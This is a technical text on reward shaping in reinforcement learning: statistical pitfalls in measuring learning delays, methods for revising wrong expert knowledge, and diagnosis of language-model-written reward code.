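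Training time should be counted in steps, because episodes vary too much in length. An episode can last 300 steps for a misled agent stuck in a dead end and 20 for an agent that reaches the goal. Short time limits can also hide a delay, because they return a stuck agent to the start. When Patterson and colleagues tested an agent on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the shorter limits made its performance look better and less variable.

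### Three measures of speed

The common measures are the area under the learning curve (AUC), the number of steps needed to reach a set success rate, and the final success rate. They can lead to completely different conclusions. In this invented example, agents train for a million steps with a test every 200,000, and the AUC is the average of the five test results.

| Knowledge | 200k | 400k | 600k | 800k | 1M | AUC | Steps to 50% | Steps to 80% |
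|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 600k | 800k |
| Map P | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 200k | not reached |
| Map Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 800k | 800k |

Map P helped and map Q did harm when measured by AUC, but the results were reversed by final success. Map Q delayed the agent by 200,000 steps at a threshold of 50% but caused no delay at 80%.

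The right measure depends on what the agent is for. If the agent is useful only once it succeeds four times out of five, the threshold should be 80%, and the experimenter should set it before training starts. AUC is a good main measure because it needs no threshold and uses every test, but a low AUC can reflect slow learning, a poor final result, or both. AUC also depends on the training budget. If training on SimpleCrossing had lasted twice as long, the time lost to the straight-line potential would have lowered the AUC by 0.06 instead of 0.12. Experimenters should therefore report the final success rate alongside AUC.

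Thresholds are also sensitive to noise in the tests. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as learned when an agent scored at least 75% on two tests in a row, each with 32 episodes. For an agent whose true success rate is 75%, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 8 points. After retesting 60 trained agents three times each, Reveron-Fonseca found that test noise accounted for 76% of the variation between runs in whether a task counted as learned. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success, but about a hundred would have been needed with the learned-or-not measure. More test episodes would reduce this noise and take much less computation than more training.

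### Runs that never reach the threshold

When a run ends before the agent reaches the threshold, we know only that its learning time exceeds the budget. Statisticians call such a time censored. Suppose ten unshaped runs reach the threshold after 300, 350, 400, 420, 450, 480, 500, 550, 600 and 700 thousand steps. Of ten runs shaped with doubtful knowledge, seven reach it after 250, 280, 300, 320, 350, 380 and 420 thousand steps, and three have not reached it when training stops at one million.

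| Summary, in thousands of steps | No knowledge | Doubtful knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the successful runs | 475 | 329 |
| Median of all runs | 465 | 365 |
| Average with each failure counted as 1,000 | 475 | 530 |
| Expected total with restarts after failure | 475 | 757 |
| Share of runs that succeeded | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Leaving out the failed runs makes the doubtful knowledge look like a clear improvement. The median includes those runs, but it would be the same if they had succeeded at 500,000 steps. If more than half of the runs fail, the median is unknown.

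Counting each failed run as if it had used the full budget gives a restricted mean, which is the average time spent within the budget. It understates the true average because the failed runs would have needed longer. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports the restricted mean and the number of runs that reached the threshold, which is a sensible minimum to report.

The restart figure is for someone who needs one working agent and starts again whenever a run fails. *COCO* (2016), a guide to assessing optimization algorithms, describes this approach. If a fraction p of runs succeeds, an average of (1 − p)/p runs fail before the first success. Here the average is 3/7 of a failed run, or 429,000 steps, and the successful run adds 329,000. The formula works only if some runs succeed, and the result depends on the budget.

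Runs sometimes stop at different times, perhaps because a machine crashes. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to programs that solve logic problems, uses each run for as long as it lasted. Suppose five of ten runs have succeeded when another crashes. Four runs are left, so the next success lowers the estimated share of runs yet to succeed from 0.5 to 0.5 × 3/4, or 0.375. If all runs have the same budget, the estimate is the share that has not yet succeeded.

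None of these methods can distinguish a slow agent from one that will never learn. In the undervalued corridor, the epsilon-greedy agent needs 64,000 attempts on average to cross three squares and 102 million to cross five. If each attempt takes 50 steps, three million steps allow 60,000 attempts. About 39% of agents will fail to cross three squares in that time, and over 99.9% will fail to cross five. The learning curves of the agents that fail will be equally flat in both cases. With ten times as many steps, almost every agent would cross three squares, but only about 0.6% would cross five.

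*PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark, treats an attempt's completion time as censored if the attempt timed out, and as infinite if it failed unrecoverably, such as by dropping an item outside the workspace. Similarly, a flat learning curve isn't enough to show that a learning agent will never succeed. That requires evidence of why it is failing, such as a proof that it no longer tries the action it needs.

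### How many runs are enough

In the 2026 navigation study, three of ten runs with the accurate potential never learned, compared with none of ten unshaped runs. If the potential had no effect, the three failures would be a random three of the twenty runs. The chance that all three come from the shaped group is

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105

If three of ten shaped runs fail and none of ten unshaped runs do, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p of about 0.21, because it also counts the case in which all three failures come from the unshaped group. With twenty runs in each group, six failures against none is the same difference in rates, but p falls to about 0.02.

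The next table assumes that no unshaped run fails and that the true failure rate with shaping is 30%.

| Runs per condition | Failures needed for p below 0.05 | Chance of seeing at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% |
| 30 | 6 | 92% |

An experiment with ten runs per condition would usually fail to detect the harm from knowledge that ruins almost a third of runs, so a p-value of 0.21 from such an experiment is not evidence that the knowledge is harmless.

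An experimenter who sees three failures in ten runs should not keep adding runs until p drops below 0.05, because repeated testing produces false alarms. It is safer to treat the first ten runs as a pilot, choose a larger number in advance, and start again with new seeds. If the conditions share seeds, the exact McNemar test is the better choice. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses it for paired yes-or-no results. The test uses only the seeds on which the conditions have different outcomes. If the failures on those seeds are all in the shaped condition, three seeds give p = 0.25 and six give about 0.03.

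Seeing no failures in a set of training runs doesn't mean the true failure rate is zero. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates that 0 failures in 50 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.1%, and the same limit applies to the success rate when there are 0 successes. By the same method, the limit for 0 in 10 is about 28%. Extra test episodes don't lower these limits, because a thousand tests of ten agents still represent only ten training runs.

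### When the average describes no run

If some runs solve the task and the rest fail outright, the average AUC falls between the two groups. If seven runs learn without trouble and score 0.93 while three learn nothing and score 0, the average is 0.65. Ten moderately delayed runs could have the same average. An engineer could restart the failed runs, but restarting wouldn't help if every run were moderately slow.

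A comparison based on few runs can easily miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN agents did very badly on PuddleWorld, a standard navigation task. A set of ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time, and its confidence interval will then be too high and too narrow. About 30 runs were enough for an accurate average in this example. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs almost always too few to support strong claims.

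*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It was designed for results pooled over many tasks, where a few extreme scores can dominate the average. On a single task, it can hide the harm that the experiment is meant to detect. If two runs in ten fail, the interquartile mean leaves out both. The paper also proposed plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which suits this problem better. With ten or twenty runs per condition, every run can also easily be plotted as a separate point.

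### Other causes of an apparent delay

If the training settings suit one condition better than another, the resulting difference can be mistaken for an effect of the knowledge. Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates on one type of agent and got AUCs of 0.42, 0.31 and 0.12. The gap between the best two is nearly as large as the delay that Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured on SimpleCrossing, where all conditions used the same standard settings and none was tuned separately. Their result shows a delay at those settings, which is what matters to an engineer who won't change them. Testing whether the delay remains after tuning requires trying the same number of settings for each condition. The tuning runs must use different seeds from the final comparison, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck.

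The effect of reward size is harder to isolate. If the training code rescales rewards, adding a shaping reward also changes the size of the task reward. One remedy is to divide rewards by the same fixed number in every condition. Another is to repeat the comparison with the potential at several strengths. If the delay disappears with a weaker potential, the cause could still be either reward size or incorrect knowledge, because a weaker potential also misleads the agent less. If correct knowledge at the original strength causes a similar delay, reward size is the more likely cause.

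A task that is too easy or too hard can hide the effect of shaping. An easy task like SimpleCrossing leaves little room for improvement. In a larger version of Syed's key-and-door task, the unshaped agents learned so little (an AUC of 0.01) that no misleading potential could have made them visibly slower. A task that the unshaped agent learns about halfway through the training budget can show either a speedup or a delay.

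An experimenter who looks at the results before choosing a measure can usually find one that supports the preferred conclusion, as maps P and Q show. With three independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 14%. Experimenters can address this by recording the main measure, the threshold, the budget and the number of runs before training, and by correcting for the number of comparisons. An unexpected pattern is still worth reporting, but it needs a new test with new seeds. In a medical data set that Syed studied, shaping appeared to improve the treatment policy in a single training run, but the effect disappeared when Syed repeated the training with five seeds.

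## Detecting wrong knowledge while the agent is training

A comparison of training runs can show that doubtful knowledge slowed an agent, but only after training has finished, and it doesn't show which part of the knowledge was wrong. An agent that found the error during training could correct it and keep using the rest. Some errors are easy to find. If the plan includes a flag in room C, the agent can go to room C and check whether the flag is there.

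### Searching for a flag that isn't there

In 2013, Efthymiadis and colleagues outlined a method called knowledge revision, in which the agent corrects the supplied plan when its experience contradicts it. The full paper followed in 2016. In the flag maze, the method works like this:

1. Before training, the agent lists the claims on which the plan depends, such as "flag C is in room C".
2. After each episode, it updates a confidence value for each claim, based on how often it has found the flag so far.
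3. If the confidence falls below 0.3, the agent marks the claim for checking.
4. When it next enters the room in question, it stops learning and searches the whole room.
5. If it finds the flag, it resets the confidence. If it doesn't, it deletes the claim at the end of the episode, and a planning program works out a new plan.

To search a room, the agent tries every action once from every square in it. When the agent runs out of untried actions on a square or steps outside the room, the simulator moves it back to a square that still has untried actions. Searching a room of 6 by 6 squares takes up to 144 actions, plus one time step each time the simulator moves the agent. The agent doesn't update its value estimates during the search, because the rewards from wandering around a room would distort them.

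Efthymiadis and colleagues illustrate the method with the one-flag maze described earlier, where the nine-step plan calls for an imaginary flag C as well as the real flag A. In the first episode, the agent happens to pick up flag A. The confidence is then 1 for flag A and 0 for flag C, so the agent marks flag C. In the second episode, it enters room C, searches every square and finds nothing. It deletes the claim about flag C, and the new plan has four steps: go to room A, take flag A, return to hall A, and go to room D, where the exit is.

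The example doesn't match the paper's definition of confidence, which is the number of successes divided by the number of failures, because one success and no failures would give 1 divided by 0. A confidence of 1 makes sense only if it means the share of episodes in which the agent found the flag. The threshold of 0.3 then means 30% of episodes, whereas under the written definition it means about 23% (3 successes for every 10 failures). If the agent had found a flag in 25 of 100 episodes, it would search for the flag if confidence were the share (0.25), but not if it were the ratio (25/75, or 0.33).

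The difference doesn't matter for an imaginary flag, because the confidence is 0 either way. It matters only for real flags that the agent seldom finds, and the worst outcome there is an unnecessary search. It is also unclear when checking begins. In the example, the agent marks a flag after one episode, but elsewhere in the paper checking begins only after a few hundred. Waiting makes sense, because an untrained agent misses most of the real flags too.

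### How well revision worked

The 2016 tests with imaginary flags had ten runs per condition. After a few hundred episodes, the agents that could revise their plan matched agents with a correct plan. The agents that couldn't revise their plan never caught up.

In the doctoral thesis *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning*, Efthymiadis (2014) ran similar tests with 30 runs per condition and included the unshaped baseline that the paper lacks. The unshaped agent did worst, so in this maze a plan with imaginary flags was still better than no plan. Revision recovered a benefit that the errors had reduced. These results support the favourable reading of the original plan-based experiments, although Efthymiadis repeats the claim in the thesis's introduction that flawed knowledge can be worse than none.

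The task also suited the method unusually well. The maze never changes, every action has a predictable effect, and the simulator can put the agent on any square. It also helped that the agent checked only claims about flags, which were the only claims that were wrong in these tests. If the maze did change, the confidence value would react slowly, because it counts every episode from the beginning. If a flag disappeared after the agent had collected it in 1,000 straight episodes, its share of successes would take more than 2,300 further episodes to fall below 0.3.

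Revision can also add to a plan. If the agent picks up a flag that the plan omits, it adds the flag to its knowledge at the end of the episode and replans. It doesn't need to search for the flag, because it already has it.

Efthymiadis tested both kinds of revision in the flag maze and in the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. In the game, the agent had to gather resources and put up a series of buildings before it could produce a Battlecruiser, a powerful ship. Some plans included units that the agent couldn't build, and others left out necessary buildings. Each run lasted 500 games and took 14 to 16 hours, and there were 30 runs per condition. The planner's records show roughly when the agents corrected their knowledge:

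| Task and error | First revision | Knowledge correct by |
|---|---|---|
| Flag maze, imaginary flags | episode 50 | episode 400 |
| Flag maze, omitted flags | episode 100 | episode 600 |
| *StarCraft*, impossible units | game 50 | game 350 |
| *StarCraft*, omitted buildings | game 30 | game 200 |

In both tasks, the revising agents eventually performed about as well as agents with a correct plan. In the maze, however, some agents never found all the omitted flags. The thesis reports 450 such cases out of "50000 experiments", but each condition had 30 runs of 50,000 episodes, so it isn't clear what was counted.

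The flawed *StarCraft* plan called for Medics and Marines, but none of the agent's eight construction actions produced them. Comparing the plan with the list of actions would have revealed the error before training began.

### Correcting a map without searching

Exhaustive search becomes impractical in large environments, and a real robot can't jump back to an earlier position. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2014), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, therefore replaced the plan with a simplified model of the task, called an abstract Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are rooms and collections of flags, and each possible move between them has a probability. A standard planning algorithm computes the value of every state in this model, and these values, optionally scaled, serve as the potential.

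Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015), in a longer paper with the same title, give the rule for correcting the map. After every episode, the agent updates the probability p of each move:

- p ← p + α(1 − p) if the agent made the move during the episode
- p ← p + α(0 − p) if it didn't

If the agent made a move that wasn't on the map, it adds the move to the map with its probability set to 1. It then recomputes all the values. With the learning rate α at 0.1, as in the tests, the probability of a door that doesn't exist would fall from 1 to below 0.5 after seven episodes and below 0.1 after 22.

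They tested the map in the flag maze with 30 runs per condition. Imaginary flags did no harm, even when the agent did not revise the map. Unlike a plan, which describes a single route, the map gives every state a value, so the potential continues to guide the agent towards the real flags. Revision helped when the map left out flags, and it helped most when the map had imaginary, missing and misplaced flags as well as wrong connections between rooms. Some of these maps contained no correct facts, but agents that revised them still performed almost as well as agents with a correct map.

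| Error | Revising a plan | Revising a map |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary flags | deletes them after a search | not needed |
| Omitted flags | adds them once found | adds them once found |
| Wrong doors and misplaced flags | not handled efficiently | corrects them gradually |
| Flags in a poor order | can't detect it | the planner works out the order from the map |
| Actions that sometimes fail | keeps changing the plan back and forth | adjusts the probabilities |

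In a second test, which involved chance, a small drone had to find a person in a building where it might be caught on the way, using a map with between two and five errors. In most of the four buildings, agents that couldn't revise the map took about 1,000 episodes to find the best policy, but in one building they needed more than 4,000 to begin improving. Agents that could revise the map quickly performed nearly as well as agents with a correct map, while agents without reward shaping still hadn't found a good policy after 3,000 episodes. By episode 15,000, all the agents performed equally well. Wrong knowledge therefore slowed learning compared with correct knowledge, but in most buildings it was still faster than learning with no knowledge.

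Both methods change the potential between episodes, so the number added on entering a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it, and the optimal policy stays the same. But the agent's estimates still reflect the old potential. If the potential depends only on the state, an engineer can correct a table of estimates by adding the old potential and subtracting the new one in every state. Otherwise the agent has to learn the difference, and in the meantime it compares actions using a mix of updated and outdated estimates.

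### The knowledge must make a claim that can fail

An agent can refute "flag C is in room C" by searching room C. A wrong order, such as "collect flag A before flag B", is harder to detect because the agent can follow it and still get a reward. The agent can only detect the mistake by trying a different order and comparing the results. The thesis therefore lists a wrong order among the errors that plan revision can't handle.

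The household plan that began with ten useless steps has the same problem. An agent that checked whether each step was possible would have found nothing wrong.

A potential given only as numbers, without supporting facts, is even harder to check. Read literally, the old map's potential of 4 at Y means that the agent can collect a return of 4 from there. An engineer can reject this before training, because no return in the seven-square maze exceeds 1. But the expert may only have meant that Y is more promising than the other squares. To refute that ranking, the agent needs to learn the true values of the squares, which is most of the work of solving the task.

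An agent can therefore check a plan or a map earlier than a potential with the same content. If an expert records the facts behind the potential, such as "there is an exit at Y", the agent can test a fact long before it has learned the values.

### The agent must reach the evidence

The agent discovers that an imaginary flag is missing because the shaping rewards lead it to the room where the flag should be. It discovers the error in the old map's exit at Y the same way, as it does with overvalued states in general.

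The agent isn't drawn to an omitted flag in this way, so it has to find the flag by chance. This probably explains why agents in the flag maze took longer to correct omissions than to delete imaginary flags, and sometimes never finished correcting them. The difference was fairly small because the maze has only seven rooms and halls, and agents following a flawed plan pass through many of them anyway. An agent could go a whole training run without finding a flag at the far end of the undervalued corridor.

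In *StarCraft*, by contrast, agents corrected omissions sooner than impossible units. This is probably because an episode ends only when the agent has produced a Battlecruiser, which requires all the necessary buildings. Every completed game therefore includes the buildings that the plan left out. An omission is easy to detect when the agent can't finish the task without discovering it. In the maze, an agent can leave with one flag and never learn about the others.

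Many real errors overvalue one place and undervalue another. The old map does both because it puts the exit at Y when the exit is beyond D. The agent will soon have evidence that Y is a dead end, but that won't show it where the real exit is. Correcting only the value of Y removes the false attraction but leaves the agent to explore without guidance.

Resets, which make an exhaustive search possible, can also help detect wrong knowledge during training. If a simulator can place the agent on any square, an engineer can start some episodes in areas the agent has neglected, including those the expert rated poorly.

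### A false claim must look different from a missing skill

Early in training, an agent fails to find real flags as well as imaginary ones, so the confidence value falls for both. The agent uses this value only to choose which flags to search for. The search then shows which of those flags are real, because it requires no skill. In a maze where every action has a fixed effect, an agent that has tried every action on every square can't have missed a flag. Efthymiadis points out that it therefore can't delete a true claim.

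This reasoning fails if collecting the item depends on something outside the room, because the search records only the agent's position. If the flag were in a locked box and the key were in another room, the agent would try everything once, find nothing and wrongly delete the flag from its knowledge.

The search takes much longer when actions succeed only some of the time. If picking up an object works one time in ten, an agent that tries once has a 90% chance of wrongly concluding that the object isn't there. It needs 29 tries to bring that risk below 5%. Trying all 144 actions in a 6-by-6 room 29 times each would take more than 4,000 steps.

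Other agents can make a true claim look false. In the 2014 paper, two agents collected flags in the same maze without sharing information, and each had its own plan for collecting all the flags. When one agent takes a flag, the other finds it missing, but the flag returns in the next episode, so deleting it from the plan would be a mistake. One agent typically gave up and went to the exit while the other collected everything. Agents with maps coordinated much better and did about as well as agents that followed a joint plan.

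The rule for correcting the map has a weakness that the exhaustive search avoids. It lowers the probability of every move the agent didn't make, whether the agent tried and failed or never went near the door. If a real door is in a part of the building the agent hasn't visited, its probability can therefore fall below 0.1 within 22 episodes, just as it does for an imaginary door. The potential of the rooms behind it may also fall, giving the agent less reason to go there. The revising agents did well anyway, perhaps because they explored a lot, taking a random action 30% of the time. In a larger environment, it would be safer to lower the probability only after the agent has attempted the move.

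### Warning signs in the rewards

If the knowledge comes as a potential function without a list of claims, an engineer can still look for problems in the training logs. One possible warning sign is that the agent's shaping reward rises while its task reward stays flat. This sign is useful when the shaping uses ordinary bonuses, but it can be misleading with potential-based shaping.

If terminal potentials are zero, the discounted shaping rewards in an episode always sum to −Φ(s₀), so the sum can't rise during training when every episode starts in the same state. If it does rise, the code has an error, such as a nonzero potential when an episode times out.

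Training logs often show undiscounted totals, and these do change. The undiscounted shaping total is

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T₋₁)]

In the seven-square maze with the old map, the direct route to G gives a total shaping reward of −1.3, while walking to Y and waiting there until a ten-step limit gives −4.3. The more the old map misleads the agent, the lower this total, so an engineer who watched only for a rising total would miss the map's error. If all the potentials were negative, time spent away from the goal would raise the total instead.

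A better method is to log the potential of the states the agent visits. An agent misled by the old map spends more and more time on squares with potentials of 3 and 4 and rarely reaches G. Correct knowledge can produce a similar log for a while, because an agent learning a long plan also reaches higher potentials before its task reward improves. But that agent should continue to reach later steps, while an agent looking for an imaginary flag stops at the same step in every episode. Stopping at the same step doesn't prove that the knowledge is wrong, because the next step may just be difficult.

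An engineer can check the potential more directly if the agent stores its estimates in a table. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent's current estimate of a state's true value is the state's potential plus the agent's best learned estimate there. The learned estimate alone therefore shows how far experience has corrected the expert. With the old map, it should eventually settle at about −3.3 at Y, which the map badly overvalues, and at +1 at D, which the map undervalues. An estimate near zero can mean that the potential is right or that the agent has rarely visited the state, so the engineer also needs visit counts for each state.

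No such sign can show on its own that the knowledge is wrong. A check for high rewards and few successes would have flagged Khabibullaev and Dandekar's three looping runs with the shortest-path potential. Training was failing in those runs, but the potential was accurate.

### Diagnosing reward code written by language models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests a rule of this kind on rewards that a language model writes as code. In the main experiments, the model was Claude Haiku 4.5. A PPO agent first trains with the model's reward for 500 episodes, and a program then checks its average reward, including shaping, and its success rate:

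- An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without solving the task.
- An average reward and a success rate both below 0.1 suggest that the shaping is too weak.

If the agent succeeds in fewer than 95% of episodes, the model receives its old code, the measurements, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, then writes a new version. After up to three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final reward.

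These rewards aren't potential-based, so an agent can collect them indefinitely. One version gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. In another run, the first version included a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding a key. After the first check, the model replaced this bonus with a reward for reaching new areas, and the success rate in the short training runs rose from 29% to 67%. After two more revisions, the fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time.

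The next table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds, for five of the grid-world tasks:

| Task | No shaping | First version | Revised version | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
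| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. Additional training doesn't explain the improvement, since unshaped agents with the same total number of episodes reached only 4.7% and 12.9% on these tasks. But on LavaGap and FourRooms, the average success rate was lower with the model's rewards than with no shaping, and revision recovered only part of the loss. An agent that succeeds 38% of the time triggers neither warning. The rules don't compare the agent with an unshaped baseline, so they can't detect that it would have done better without the extra rewards.

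The warnings may have contributed little to the gains. When the model received only the measurements, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also received the general list of mistakes, but no warnings about the current run, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. With the warnings included, success was 10 and 16 points higher, but these differences could be due to chance.

In a stricter test, Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each received the same list and a full description of the task's interface before writing their first version. Each model worked on the same two tasks with ten paired seeds. Revision changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first versions often needed less repair because the models had better instructions when writing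 them.

The warning about collecting bonuses also produced false alarms. An agent that has learned to fetch the key but can't yet open the door also has a high shaped reward and few successes, so the warning can lead the model to remove a useful bonus. In a test with only three seeds per condition, turning the warning off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% and made almost no difference on DoorKey-8×8. Longer trial runs may also help, since extending them from 500 to 800 episodes raised success on KeyCorridor from 40% to 100%, again with only three seeds. No single threshold worked best on both tasks.

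The rule failed in two simulated running tasks that reward speed and have no definition of success. The program always recorded a success rate of zero, while average rewards were around 2,000. As a result, the warning appeared after every trial run, and the model removed parts of the reward that were working. A replacement rule compared the agent's rewards in the first and second halves of the trial run. It stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results.

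The study also tested a method that does not diagnose why a reward fails. Haiku wrote two rewards, a program kept the one whose agent did better on the task itself, and Haiku then wrote two revisions of it using only the measurements. The best candidate went on to full training. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, this method averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with warnings. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results on these two tasks gave no sign that diagnosing failures worked better than trying several rewards and keeping the best.

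## Limiting the damage when the knowledge cannot be checked

An agent cannot test expert advice that makes no factual claim, such as a preference for one action over another or a reward function written without stating the facts behind it. An engineer can still limit how strongly and for how long such advice affects the agent. The simplest way is to fade the advice out on a fixed schedule, whatever its quality.

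### Why a learned potential lost the guarantee

A potential has to rate states, but people often find it easier to reward actions, for example with a bonus for every step to the right or down. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such reward into a potential, which they called dynamic potential-based advice. The agent keeps a second table, Φ(s, a), with a potential for each pair of state and action. It learns this table in the same way as its value estimates, but from the expert's reward with the sign reversed. The shaping reward for a step is then

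γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Once the table has settled, Φ(s, a) equals γΦ(s′, a′) minus the expert's reward, on average. The shaping reward therefore equals the expert's reward, which is why the method reverses the sign.

But the agent then ends up with an ordinary bonus on top of the task reward, which can change the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in the original proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. From any time t onwards, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the table at time t. This total depends on the action, so the agent has to add Φₜ(s, a) back before it compares actions. The 2015 proof used the initial table instead. Because that table was zero everywhere, the agent seemed to need no correction, but this is true only for the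 first action of training.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, γ was 0.3, and a bad expert gave 1 for every step away from the goal. As with the bonus in the seven-square maze, moving back and forth then earns more than finishing, with a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, compared with 1 for entering the goal. Over 50 runs, agents that added the current table back converged to the optimal policy, while agents using the 2015 method did not, even with more exploration at the start.

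The correction made agents learn more slowly with a good expert, who rewarded steps towards the goal, than with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the moving potential, and the algebra behind Wiewiora's equivalence shows how it happens. The corrected agent picks actions by the sum Q + Φ. In that sum, the shaping terms cancel, as they do for a fixed potential, but each change in Φ remains. Because of the reversed sign, the early changes are negative for the actions the expert recommends, so good advice makes good actions look worse.

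### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues then dropped the shaping reward altogether. In their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns Q from the task reward alone. In a separate table W, it learns the value of collecting the expert's rewards. It picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξW(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. After C episodes, the advice has no direct influence, and the agent continues as an ordinary SARSA learner. (The paper stores W with a minus sign and subtracts it, which gives the same result.)

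Since the expert's reward never enters Q, the agent has no shaped estimates to unlearn when the advice ends. If the advice came from a potential function that was faded out, the agent would still have some shaped estimates to unlearn.

In the four-square grid, agents with explicit shaping found the optimal policy whether the expert's advice was good or bad, and with good advice they learned slightly faster than unshaped agents. Good advice clearly sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in CartPole. Behboudian and colleagues did not test bad advice on these larger tasks, so the evidence that the method works despite bad advice comes from the four-square grid.

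They also chose the speed of fading to suit the quality of the advice. Of the four values tried in the small grid, the best C was 50 for the good expert and 5 for the bad one. Someone with doubtful advice doesn't know which case applies. Trying several values would take several training runs, and an unshaped agent might have solved the task by then.

### What bad advice costs before it fades

Take square B in the seven-square maze, where the old map recommends north and the correct step is east. The true values of these actions are 0.66 and 0.81, a gap of about 0.15. Suppose the advice table rates north 1 higher than east. Even an agent that knows the true values will go north as long as ξ is above 0.15:

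| Fading period C | Misled episodes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 43 |
| 200 | 170 |

In general, the agent follows the advice for a fraction 1 − g/G of the period over which the advice's weight falls to zero, where g is the true gap between the two actions and G is the gap in the advice. It therefore follows advice longest when the advice is strong and the choice makes little difference to the return. An agent that has not yet found the goal cannot detect the true gap, so it follows the advice until the weight reaches zero.

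Bad advice can waste far more steps than a reader might expect from these episode counts. On the 20-by-20 grid, Behboudian and colleagues used a C of 100, and each episode could last up to 10,000 steps. Advice that kept the agent away from the goal for all 100 episodes would waste a million steps, while a direct walk to the goal takes about 40. Random actions would probably end some of those episodes earlier.

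A fixed schedule still has a much better worst case than the undervalued corridor, where the wait grows exponentially. If the agent is no worse off at the end of the schedule than at the start, the advice has delayed it by at most C episodes. But bad advice can leave the agent worse off, for example by leading it to a lesser goal. Q will then contain real, positive estimates for that goal, and a mostly greedy agent may keep returning to it long after the advice ends.

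In the small grid, the exploration rate ε fell from 0.1 to 0 during training. If ε and ξ fall together, the agent stops exploring just as the advice stops influencing it. It would be safer to start lowering ε only after ξ has reached zero.

### Learning a weight for the advice

A fixed schedule fades good and bad advice at the same speed. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the agent work out how much the advice is worth. It trains on the reward

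r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where f is the expert's shaping reward and z is a weight that a neural network sets for each state and action. A weight of zero switches the advice off, and a negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus.

This is a two-level optimisation. On the lower level, the agent improves its policy using the combined reward. On the upper level, the algorithm changes the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of the task reward. The hard part is working out how a small change in a weight would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input, which makes it easy to calculate how the policy responds to them. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, and the third traces it through every update so far.

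The experiments tested PPO agents on a version of CartPole in which the only task reward was −1 for letting the pole fall. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and each method had 20 runs of 1.2 million steps. In one test, the expert's reward was harmful because it subtracted 0.1 every time the agent reduced the pole's tilt. Agents that simply added this reward performed badly throughout, as did agents using the 2015 method. When the agent could apply any amount of force, the two tracing methods ended at about 180 steps per episode, roughly what PPO reached without advice, while the method with the extra input ended at 130. When the agent could choose only between fixed forces, the tracing methods finished above unshaped PPO, which reached 170. Their weights on the expert's reward had become negative, which turned the penalty for reducing the tilt into a bonus.

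These results concern final performance. Hu and colleagues marked the level that unshaped PPO reached with a line but did not show when it got there, so readers cannot tell from the plots whether learning was delayed. A follow-up test gives a better idea of the delay. New agents that started with the weights from the first test learned much faster and ended up better than unshaped PPO, so much of the first run must have gone into discovering that the advice was backwards.

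Learning fewer weights takes less data. When the advice was entirely good or entirely bad, the agent learned faster and reached a better result with a single weight for all states than with any of the three methods. The single weight worked less well when the advice was good for a pole leaning right and bad for a pole leaning left, since no one value suits both. With random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, even separate weights did not fully protect the agent. In the version with fixed forces, all three methods ended at about 150 steps, compared with 170 for PPO without advice.

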